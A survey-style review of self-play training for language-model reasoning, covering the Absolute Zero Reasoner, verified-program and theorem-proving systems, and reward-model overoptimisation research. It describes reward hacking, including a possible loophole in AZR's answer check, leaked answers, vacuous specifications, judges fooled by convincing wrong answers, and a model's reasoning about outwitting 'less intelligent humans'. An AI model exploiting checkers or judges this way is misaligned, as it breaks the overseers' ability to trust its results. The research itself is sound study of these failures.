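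Zhao and colleagues emphasize transfer from code to mathematics most. AZR trained only on programs, yet its mathematics average rose by 10.9 points when it started from Qwen2.5-7B and by 15.2 when it started from the Coder model. Six models trained on human coding problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. This comparison exaggerates AZR's advantage, because four of the six started from instruction-tuned models that already scored about 37 in mathematics, close to AZR's final score. The other two started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, less than a third of AZR's gain from the same model.

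### Larger models and a weaker result for Llama

Zhao and colleagues report that AZR helps larger models more. The averages for Qwen2.5-14B in this table are calculated from its scores on the nine benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
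| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The trend is clear among the Coder models but slight among the ordinary Qwen models, where doubling the size added one point to the gain. The largest Coder model also began with surprisingly low scores. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, it scored 10.7, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 18.4. These low scores probably understate its mathematical ability, so part of its improvement may come from learning the answer format. Zhao and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the method, but none separates this effect from better reasoning.

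Improvement also varied by test. Training on puzzles about programs does not always make a model better at writing them. On HumanEval+, which tests the writing of short programs, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.2 to 71.3 and the 14-billion-parameter model's fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

Llama-3.1-8B gained the least. AZR raised its average by 3.2 points, while SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained the same model on human mathematics problems, raised it by 4.5. Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gain to the weaker starting model, which fits their view that AZR works best on capable models. Alternatively, something about the Qwen models may make them unusually easy to improve. The study included only one Llama model, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

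### How much does training the proposer add?

In their ablations, Zhao and colleagues removed one part of AZR at a time, starting from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of AZR | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction only | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| No past tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Training for the solver only | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
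| Full method | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

In the solver-only version, the model still writes its own tasks but gets no reward for writing good ones. It gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full method, so about four-fifths of the gain did not require training the proposer. Removing past tasks from the prompt reduced the gain by 3.0 points, more than twice the 1.4 points lost without proposer training. Variety among the tasks seems to matter more than a reward for making them the right difficulty.

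The remaining 1.4-point difference is not very reliable. It comes mostly from mathematics, where the difference is 2.4 points over six tests. Two of those tests are the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. Four or five more correct answers on those 60 problems would have closed the mathematics gap. Zhao and colleagues say that training the proposer may not be the most critical factor for now, and suggest that the two roles may interfere when one model learns both.

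*CompassPlay* (2026) is mainly about a different reward for the proposer, but it also reruns AZR with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The rerun used different benchmarks from the original study and 200 training steps instead of 500.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.6 |
| Solver only | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Full AZR | 47.7 | 56.9 |

Here training the proposer made no clear difference in mathematics. The 0.3-point gap is well within the variation between runs of AZR, which had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over three runs. In coding, the full method was 1.9 points ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.7, which looks more like a real effect, although the solver-only figure comes from a single run. Two of the three coding tests also require predicting a program's input or output, as AZR's abduction and deduction training tasks do.

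In the original study, the trained proposer helped mostly in mathematics and hardly at all in coding, while the rerun showed the reverse. Differences in the starting models and benchmarks may explain this. But a large and dependable effect from training the proposer should have shown up in both subjects in at least one of the experiments.

Other attempts to improve the proposer had similar results. Zhao and colleagues tried extra rewards for more complicated programs and for programs unlike earlier ones, but neither made a significant difference to performance. Complexity and variety rose during training anyway. They also had the proposer build new programs out of old ones, but it often returned the old program unchanged, which made the puzzle no harder.

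These results don't show that self-made tasks are useless, because the solver-only models also trained on them. A test of their value would train the solver on the same three kinds of puzzle, built from a fixed set of human-written programs. The LeetCode experiment comes closest, but the model in it kept adding its own programs.

### A small independent reproduction

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Wingard describes how a team of three tried to reproduce the Absolute Zero Reasoner in about five days, as the final project of a training course. To save time, they used a 3-billion-parameter model and replaced general Python programs with a single type of problem, finding inverses modulo a prime number. A typical problem is to find the number that, when multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 7 (the answer is 5).

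The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 training steps, but this is weak support for self-play. Until about step 180, the model could not format its proposals correctly, and whenever a proposal was badly formatted, the solver practised on a problem that the team had generated in advance. Most of the run was therefore closer to ordinary reinforcement learning on a supplied set of problems. When the proposals became usable, held-out accuracy dropped. Wingard suspects that it would have recovered in a longer run, but the team did not get to test this.

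Wingard also points to other work from the time in which Qwen models improved even when their rewards were spurious, meaning they did not depend on getting the answer right. If a Qwen model can gain several points that way, a rise in its scores is not enough to show that AZR's puzzles taught it anything. Running AZR with random rewards would help to settle whether they did, as would testing it on more models from other families.

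### New abilities or better odds?

Chae, Alam and Rastogi, in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, examined whether AZR lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose training raises the probability of solving a problem from 2 to 20 percent. That is a large improvement with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the model would solve the problem more than 99 percent of the time even before training. Pass@k with a large k therefore shows which problems a model can solve at all, rather than how reliably it solves them.

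They compared AZR's 3- and 7-billion-parameter Coder models with their starting models on two coding benchmarks and two editions of AIME, allowing up to 512 attempts at each coding problem and 2,048 at each AIME problem. The AZR models did better with few attempts, but by the maximum number of attempts the starting models were slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that AZR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

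That is still a practical gain, since most users ask a question once, not 2,000 times. But it counts against Zhao and colleagues' hope that this kind of training could lead to superhuman reasoning, at least for models of this size after one training run.

Chae and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that self-play cannot give any probability to a solution that the starting model would never produce. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text. A more convincing, practical version is that a solution so unlikely that it never appears during training can never earn a reward. But practice on one problem can make the solution to another more likely, as AZR's improvement in mathematics shows, so this limit is not absolute either.

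Their other measurements describe what happens during training:

- **Difficulty.** They took 800 deduction questions from different stages of training and had the trained and untrained models answer each one eight times. The later questions were harder and drew longer answers, and the trained model adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty more than the untrained one did.
- **Variety.** The model's choices of words became less varied as training went on, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The decline was slower in a version that did not train the proposer.
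- **Changes to the weights.** AZR left about 46 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights unchanged. Two conventional reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model left 94 and 98 percent unchanged, and instruction tuning left 3 percent. These are published models with different recipes, so the comparison cannot show that self-play caused the difference.

Chae and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward so that it peaked at a solve rate of one half, as R-Zero's does. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent. They conclude that R-Zero's success must come more from its other components.

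The Absolute Zero paper nevertheless calls the proposer the critical component of AZR. Its results show that the proposer produces steadily harder questions, but the solver-only experiments suggest that a model can make most of the same progress without being trained to propose them.

### Why running code is harder to fool

Zhao and colleagues argue that running code helps to prevent reward hacking. The interpreter only compares values, so the length and style of an answer cannot affect its score.

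The interpreter also stays accurate as the policy changes, because a program's output doesn't depend on the model's answers. Its labels are as accurate for hard deduction tasks as for easy ones, whereas R-Zero's majority votes were less accurate on harder questions.

Zhao and colleagues did not run AZR with a learned reward model in place of the interpreter, which would have tested the argument. Their results table does allow a rough comparison, because it includes AceCoder models trained with a learned reward model and others trained with a rule-based reward. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the reward-model version scored 47.9 and the rule-based version 46.2. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the reward-model version scored 42.4 and the rule-based version 44.3. A learned reward evidently does not ruin every training run. The case for the interpreter is stronger for long runs, in which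 the policy has more time to find the reward model's weaknesses.

The interpreter's result is also reliable only if the code that checks answers is sound. In the version printed in the paper, the check for deduction loads the program and then evaluates the solver's answer as Python. An answer that called the program, such as f([1, 2, 5]), might pass without the solver working out the output, unless another step blocked it. Zhao and colleagues do not report that this happened.

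Zhao and colleagues report that some programs contained global variables, which are values set outside the main function, and that these could reveal the answer the solver was supposed to find. Removing the variables made performance worse, so they left them in. They suggest that the solver may still learn from reasoning its way to an answer that is already visible. Deleting the proposer's comments, which are notes in a program that Python ignores, also lowered performance, this time significantly. The comments may have served as hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

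A correct final answer can also follow from muddled reasoning. In one induction task printed in the paper, the solver had to write a program that sorts a list, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It calculated 10 for an example whose output was 20, and suggested that the given outputs might be wrong. It then wrote the correct program, which would earn the full reward.

### The "uh-oh moment"

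The interpreter receives only programs and answers, so the reward does not depend on what the model writes while it reasons. Zhao and colleagues found several worrying passages in the Llama model's reasoning and called this the "uh-oh moment". In the example they print, from step 132, the reasoning describes a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" Python function whose output would be very hard to predict. The plan's stated purpose is to outwit various intelligent machines, along with "less intelligent humans".

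This is less alarming in context. The model was acting as the proposer, whose prompt asks for a difficult puzzle to be used as an IQ test. Its stated wish to outsmart whoever takes the test exaggerates that assignment, and it did nothing except write a puzzle. A single passage cannot show whether the words reflect a more general tendency, and Zhao and colleagues do not say how often such passages appeared or whether they became more common during training.

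The paper concludes that a system still needs human oversight even when people don't write its tasks, and it names safety as a limitation it does not address. Checking answers more strictly would not help with this problem, because a puzzle gets the same reward whether or not the reasoning that comes with it contains a hostile remark.

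## Letting a proof checker decide

The Absolute Zero Reasoner grades its solver's programs on a few inputs, so a program that fails on some other input can still earn the full reward. A proof that a program is correct can prevent this, because it covers every input the task permits.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

Wilf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that sorts a list. Their three tests require it to leave [1, 2, 3] and the empty list unchanged and to turn [3, 2, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 2, 3]. A function that reverses a list if the first number is larger than the last, and otherwise does nothing, passes all three tests but turns [2, 3, 1] into [1, 3, 2].

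Another test would catch this function, but any finite set of tests misses some wrong functions, and training can steer a solver towards them. Formal verification starts from a specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs are allowed and what must be true of the output. A tool then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every allowed input, which is impossible for the reversing function.

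Let Y be the set of correct programs for a task and Z the set that a verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if it accepts only correct programs (Z ⊆ Y) and complete if it accepts all of them (Y ⊆ Z). The three sorting tests are complete, since any correct sorting function passes them, but they are not sound.

Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, has the opposite strengths. It is sound with respect to the specification if Verus and the software it relies on work properly, but it rejects some correct programs. A 1953 theorem by H. G. Rice implies that no general tool for ordinary programming languages can be both sound and complete. Programmers therefore help Verus by adding annotations. In a loop that finds the largest number in a list, for example, an annotation might state that the current candidate is at least as large as every number checked so far.

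In self-play, an unsound verifier is usually worse than an incomplete one, because it rewards some wrong answers and training then makes them more common. An incomplete verifier rejects some correct answers, which wastes them but does not reinforce errors as long as training does not penalise rejected answers.

### Self-play with verified programs

Wilf and colleagues built Propose, Solve, Verify (PSV) on this principle. The proposer writes specifications, and the solver writes Rust programs with the annotations that Verus needs. One specification in the paper describes a function that finds the largest number in a list. The list must not be empty, no entry may exceed the result, and some entry must equal it. Without the last condition, a function that always returned the largest integer its type allows would meet the specification.

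Each round has five steps:

1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification collected so far, and Verus checks them.
2. A fresh copy of the starting model trains on the verified programs, with at most one per specification.
3. The system labels each specification by its solve rate: easy for eight or more successes, medium for two to seven, hard for one and impossible for none.
4. The proposer sees 12 labelled specifications, three of each kind, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. A quarter of the requests go to each label.
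5. Verus discards malformed proposals, which make up about half of the total, and the rest join the collection.

The proposer's weights never change, so it adapts only through the examples and labels in its prompt. The solver trains only on successes because Verus is incomplete and rejects some correct programs, so penalising failures would penalise those programs too.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and began with 274 specifications from Dafny2Verus, a collection translated from another verification language. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on verified versions of two programming benchmarks, MBPP (78 problems) and HumanEval (85 functions). AlphaVerus is an earlier system that relies on prompting.

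| Method | MBPP, one attempt | MBPP, ten attempts | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | 6.5 | 24.6 | 7.2 | 18.0 |
| Training without new problems | 11.0 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 20.0 |
| PSV | 25.3 | 41.5 | 16.2 | 23.1 |

Adding self-made problems more than doubled the single-attempt score on MBPP. The effect on HumanEval was smaller, and with ten attempts it was not statistically significant. Increasing the number of new questions per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the MBPP score from 21.8 to 32.0 but left HumanEval at about 14.

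The improvement of up to 9.6 times reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different experiment, in which training began with MBPP's own specifications but not their solutions. PSV solved 36.8 percent of the problems there, while training without new problems solved 3.8 percent. This baseline did worse than AlphaVerus did without any training, so the ratio makes PSV's gain look larger than a comparison with AlphaVerus would.

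Wilf and colleagues then removed parts of the method. These are single-attempt scores, again with Dafny2Verus as the seed.

| Version of PSV | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| No verification of solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Without verification, the solver trained on everything it wrote, right or wrong. It then did about as well on MBPP as a model that had not practised on any new problems, and worse on HumanEval. So the new problems helped only when their solutions were checked. The experiment compares proof with no check, not with unit tests, so it does not measure how much a proof adds to a good test suite.

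The difficulty labels had a modest effect. Removing them lowered the average over all benchmarks and numbers of attempts by 5.6 percent, and the drop in the single-attempt MBPP score was not statistically significant. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely. The average solve rate was 55 percent for specifications meant to be easy and 36 percent for those meant to be hard, with much overlap. Using the same examples in every prompt lowered the benchmark average more, by 10.6 percent, so variety mattered more than difficulty, as it seemed to for the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

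Repeated rounds helped. The Dafny2Verus score was 42.3 when the proposer wrote 1,000 new questions over five rounds, and 21.0 when it wrote them all at once.

### Starting from nothing but axioms

A mathematical theorem can be the same kind of task, with the statement as the specification and the proof as the answer. Poesia, Broman and colleagues tried this without human proofs in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). Their agent, Minimo, starts with a language model with random weights and the axioms of a single field (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory).

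A model with random weights would normally write gibberish. Minimo therefore limits each next symbol to those that can continue a well-formed statement. The result is grammatical but often false, such as 2 + 1 = 0. Training then ran for five rounds:

1. The model writes 200 conjectures.
2. A tree search similar to AlphaZero's, guided by the same model, tries to prove each one.
3. The system measures the difficulty of each proved statement by how unlikely the model was to choose the steps of its proof. It labels the least likely tenth "hard", the most likely half "trivial" and the rest "easy".
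4. The model trains on the proofs, and on writing statements to match a given label, so that it can aim for hard ones in the next round.

At first, the search proved only 10 to 20 percent of the conjectures. Minimo also makes use of the failed searches by relabelling them. A search that fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove 2 + 1 = 3 on the way, and the system then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as the conjecture it had set out to prove. A single search can yield hundreds of true statements. Without relabelling, the model ended up proposing only easy conjectures.

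The proofs of its own conjectures grew longer over training.

| Field | Average proof, steps | Longest proof, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 → 5 | 4 → 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 → 4.21 | 5 → 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 | 4 → 7 |

Longer proofs could just reflect clumsier statements, so theorems that people chose are better evidence. Poesia and colleagues used 35 from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten from the Natural Number Game, which teaches formal proof. Later versions of the agent proved more of these theorems, and only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the correct variable. These are small tests of elementary mathematics, but the agent had learned only from its own conjectures.

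The statements also became clumsier. In the last round, the group-theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to a fixed library. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms and cannot cite a theorem it has already proved, and proofs without such lemmas can be exponentially longer. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* describes an agent that also begins with axioms but saves and reuses useful theorems. It has discovered tens of thousands of theorems, which also help language models with their proofs.

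### Conjectures just within reach

Most work on theorem proving starts with a model trained on human proofs. The usual method, expert iteration, has the model attempt a fixed list of statements, trains it on the proofs that succeed, and repeats. Progress stalls when only hard statements are left. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports a stage at which 2.5 million attempts on unproved statements produced just 131 correct proofs.

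Their Self-play Theorem Prover, STP, adds easier targets. One model plays both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer takes a theorem the prover has already proved, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. For example, given 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it proposed 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement on the original list, and a proof checker (Lean in the main experiment) decides which succeed.

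The conjecturer then trains on those of its conjectures that meet three conditions:

- Between one and eight of the 32 attempts succeeded, a solve rate of at most one quarter.
- A successful proof used the lemma that the conjecturer was given.
- The statement was not long relative to its shortest proof. This "elegance" filter removes the worst fifth, to discourage conjectures that are merely complicated.

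STP also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, so that the conjectures do not narrow to one topic. The prover trains on correct proofs of anything it solved in fewer than half of its attempts.

Dong and Ma ran 48 rounds of STP in Lean, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. STP proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, a list of about 89,000 statements. The previous best result, 13.2 percent, came from expert iteration on a different model, but expert iteration from STP's own starting model also fell well behind STP. STP probably did better because it had many successful proofs to learn from, since the prover proved at least 47 percent of the conjectures.

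On miniF2F, a test of competition mathematics, STP solved 65.0 percent of the problems within 3,200 attempts each, compared with 54.9 percent for the same base model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Part of the difference comes from practising on the benchmark's validation problems, without which STP scored 61.1 percent. On ProofNet, which covers university mathematics, the lead was smaller, at 23.9 percent to 22.0 percent.

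Not every conjecture that met the conditions was interesting. One stated that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, although the remainder is always 0.

### A large but fixed supply of problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained a prover without a trained conjecturer. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model first translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem. AlphaProof then trained by searching for either a proof or a disproof of each statement, chosen at random, so even a bad translation was a usable exercise.

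AlphaProof's curriculum adapts by choosing among existing problems. It favours problems that the prover sometimes solves over those it always or never solves. The translator also improved during the project, but it was trained to translate accurately, not to write problems of the right difficulty.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates new exercises during the attempt. A Gemini model is prompted with examples from a set of 791 problems and variants, and it writes hundreds of thousands of simplifications, generalisations and related statements. The prover then trains on them. Hubert and colleagues describe no step that trains this generator on the prover's results. The score on past International Mathematical Olympiad problems still rose from 43.7 percent with a long search to 58.3 percent with this extra training.

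At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of such training on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to silver-medal level. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, in which agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro revise a draft proof in response to Lean's error messages.

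Training a conjecturer may still be useful despite AlphaProof's success. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 days of computing on Google's TPU chips, and creating the problems took another 100,000. A fixed source with fewer problems may run out sooner. In Lean experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a solver quickly learned all it could from a frozen proposer's problems.

### Conditions for continued growth

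Dong and Ma wanted an algorithm that could improve indefinitely without more data. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) work out conditions under which an algorithm would do this. They represent all theorems as points in an infinite network. Two theorems are linked if every prover of the kind under study is about as likely to prove one as the other.

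The argument starts with a prover that succeeds on its training theorems with probability at least p. The conjecturer moves at random from a known theorem to a linked one. By assumption, the chance of success differs by at most p/2 between linked theorems, so the prover still has at least a p/2 chance on the new theorem. The prover will therefore find a proof in a reasonable number of attempts, and that proof joins the training data for the next round.

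Two quantities determine whether this leads to lasting growth. Training may fail on a share ε of the theorems. And for any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of the links from its members must lead outside the set. Chen and Li prove that, with high probability, the number of theorems the prover can prove after t rounds is at least

C · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

where C depends mainly on the starting theorems. This grows exponentially if ε is below 1/(2κ²). Suppose κ is 2, as in a branching tree where every theorem has four neighbours. Training must then fail on less than 12.5 percent of theorems. If it fails on 5 percent, the guaranteed number grows by about 18 percent per round.

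The condition on links excludes some natural cases, such as theorems that form a single line. A block of 1,000 neighbours on that line would have only two links leading out, and no fixed κ would work for blocks of every size. The prover could still advance along the line, but only one step at a time in each direction.

It is also unclear whether real mathematics satisfies the other assumptions. In the model, every linked statement is a true theorem that the prover has a fair chance of proving, but Minimo and STP both generated many conjectures they could not prove. The result gives sufficient conditions for growth, but it is not evidence that existing systems meet them.

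Even exponential growth could be disappointing, because the prover might learn nothing but increasingly complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, which counts the theorems within a few links of something the prover knows. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems come from two separate areas can reach more new ones. Their improved conjecturer favours neighbours that spread out in this way.

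### What a proof leaves open

A proof guarantees that the answer meets the specification, but the specification may be wrong. In the sorting example, Wilf and colleagues describe a specification that requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. A full specification would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

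A specification can also require nothing of a program. For example, if it allows only lists with more than five entries and fewer than three, no input qualifies, so every program satisfies it. PSV's filter would probably let such a specification through. Wilf and colleagues write that the filter checks logical consistency, but it has Verus assume that a missing program is correct, so Verus checks only the specification's form. Verus would then accept almost any solution, and the solver would train on it.

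Formal statements often contain mistakes even when they come from problems written by humans. Before the 2024 Olympiad, experts judged AlphaProof's translations correct for 60 percent of a sample of Olympiad problems and 64 percent of a sample from the Putnam university competition. Dong and Ma examined 20 LeanWorkbook statements that STP had not proved and found that 13 were unprovable, although 16 of the 20 were accurate translations. Many of the original problems left out a necessary assumption. From this sample, they estimate that even a perfect prover would prove only 39 to 69 percent of LeanWorkbook, so STP's 28.5 percent is better than it first appears.

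An unprovable statement mostly wastes computing time, since a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. A provable statement that misses the point is harder to notice, because training still rewards the solver for proving it.

The larger limit is the small range of tasks that people can state formally. AlphaProof left out Olympiad geometry because Lean's mathematical library did not support it well, and its translator correctly translated only a third of the sampled combinatorics problems. PSV's benchmarks consist of short, self-contained functions. For a whole application, someone would first have to say precisely what it should do in every situation.

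## Whether a learned judge withstands training against it

A learned judge is the practical choice for tasks that nobody can fully specify, such as writing a letter of condolence. Its usefulness depends on how long its scores stay reliable while a policy trains to raise them.

### Why training finds a judge's errors

As a policy trains, its answers become less like those the judge learned from. The optimiser makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the judge overrates them.

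Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish errors that behave like random noise from errors that appear only when answers become unusual. Suppose a score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. The expected gain in quality is then the gain in score multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

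If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The score overstates the improvement, but quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise cannot explain why quality sometimes falls.

True quality falls only if the judge's errors grow as the policy changes its answers. A bias toward long answers is one example, because the policy can write answers far longer than any in the judge's training data. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias while true quality stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias shifts all scores equally, so it cannot make them rise while quality drops.

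Self-play can make this worse. When people supply the prompts, only the answers drift away from the judge's training data. In self-play, a proposer writes the questions, so they drift too, and the proposer usually gets more reward for questions that the solver handles badly.

### The overoptimisation curve

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and most of those labels were used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a policy to raise a smaller model's score and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

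They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where R(d) is the gain over the starting policy, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments, and log is the natural logarithm. A larger α means that optimisation pays off faster, and a larger β means that the judge's errors catch up sooner. The formula does not hold very close to d = 0. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the judge picks one, the formula was R(d) = d · (α − β · d). Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

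Take α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, and suppose the measured reward is 1.2 · d. (In the experiments it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.)

| d | KL divergence | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 7.2 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | 9.6 | −0.32 |

The true reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1, which is at about d = 2.7 here. After that, the measured reward keeps climbing while the answers get worse, and by d = 8 the policy is worse than it was before training.

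Larger judges had a smaller β, so training against them could go further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the policy made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The finding matters for self-play because self-rewarding and eva both use DPO.

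### What the 2026 measurements add

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If people have compared M pairs of answers and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

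√min(log M, K)

As long as K is smaller than log M, the policy can still gain by moving further. Beyond that point, the data cannot support more improvement, and the policy risks exploiting the judge's errors. Extra data helps very little because of the logarithm. Doubling the limit set by the data requires making log M four times as large, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

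To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak reward, although for the smallest judge a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed pool and did not train a policy, so the rule may not hold in reinforcement learning. If it does, it limits self-play with a frozen judge, because more rounds increase K but not M. Eventually further rounds cannot help, even if nothing goes visibly wrong.

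In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. They used a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories, to label data for smaller judges. They then trained policies through DPO, using the smaller judges' preferences between new pairs of stories. Finally, they used the reference judge's preferences to give the policies Elo ratings, as used in chess.

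One 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before giving its verdict, and training had raised its agreement with the reference on a fixed test from 60 to about 83 percent. The policy trained against it reached a rating of 803, then dropped to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the same judge as it was before that training ended at 542. The judge that agreed more often with the reference gave the worse final result, although its policy would have been well ahead if training had stopped at the peak.

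Raychev and colleagues found other cases in which the more accurate judge was worse for training. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another experiment, a judge saved partway through its training, with 79 percent accuracy, was a better source of reward than a later version with 82 percent. Accuracy on a fixed test is evidently a poor way to choose between judges for training, though bigger judges generally helped, even when they were bigger than the policy.

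The results also qualify the earlier finding about policy size. Against the reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while two smaller policies peaked near the end of training. Stronger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner.

The evidence comparing the two kinds of judge is weaker. Like the judges that came out ahead, the reference judge gave only verdicts, so it may share their preferences. In one of the winning runs, 94 percent of the stories opened with the same line, which few readers would want. A different large model preferred the stories from the winning runs in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

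### An audit with hidden answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a judge on grade-school mathematics questions with an answer key, which, unlike a learned reference, cannot share the judge's errors. The judge never saw the key. A Qwen3-4B model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected, and compared the judge's verdicts with the key on 1,319 other questions.

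The judge accepted 72 percent of the answers before training and 94 percent afterwards, while the share of correct answers went from 21 to 20 percent. Over five rounds, its acceptance rate stayed near 90 percent and accuracy remained flat.

To test whether the judge's reward caused the inflation, Zhou ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. The judge's acceptance rate hardly changed, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval. But a gain of only 3 points with perfect labels suggests that this short training run could not have improved accuracy much with any reward. So the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weaker evidence against the judge than the growing number of wrong answers it accepted.

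Those wrong answers had become more convincing. On a sample of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 percent of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89 percent after it. The wrong answers it accepted after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were also shorter than those it accepted before, so padding does not explain the increase.

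Zhou then gave all the answers to other judges that had not been used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training, percent | After training, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
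| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

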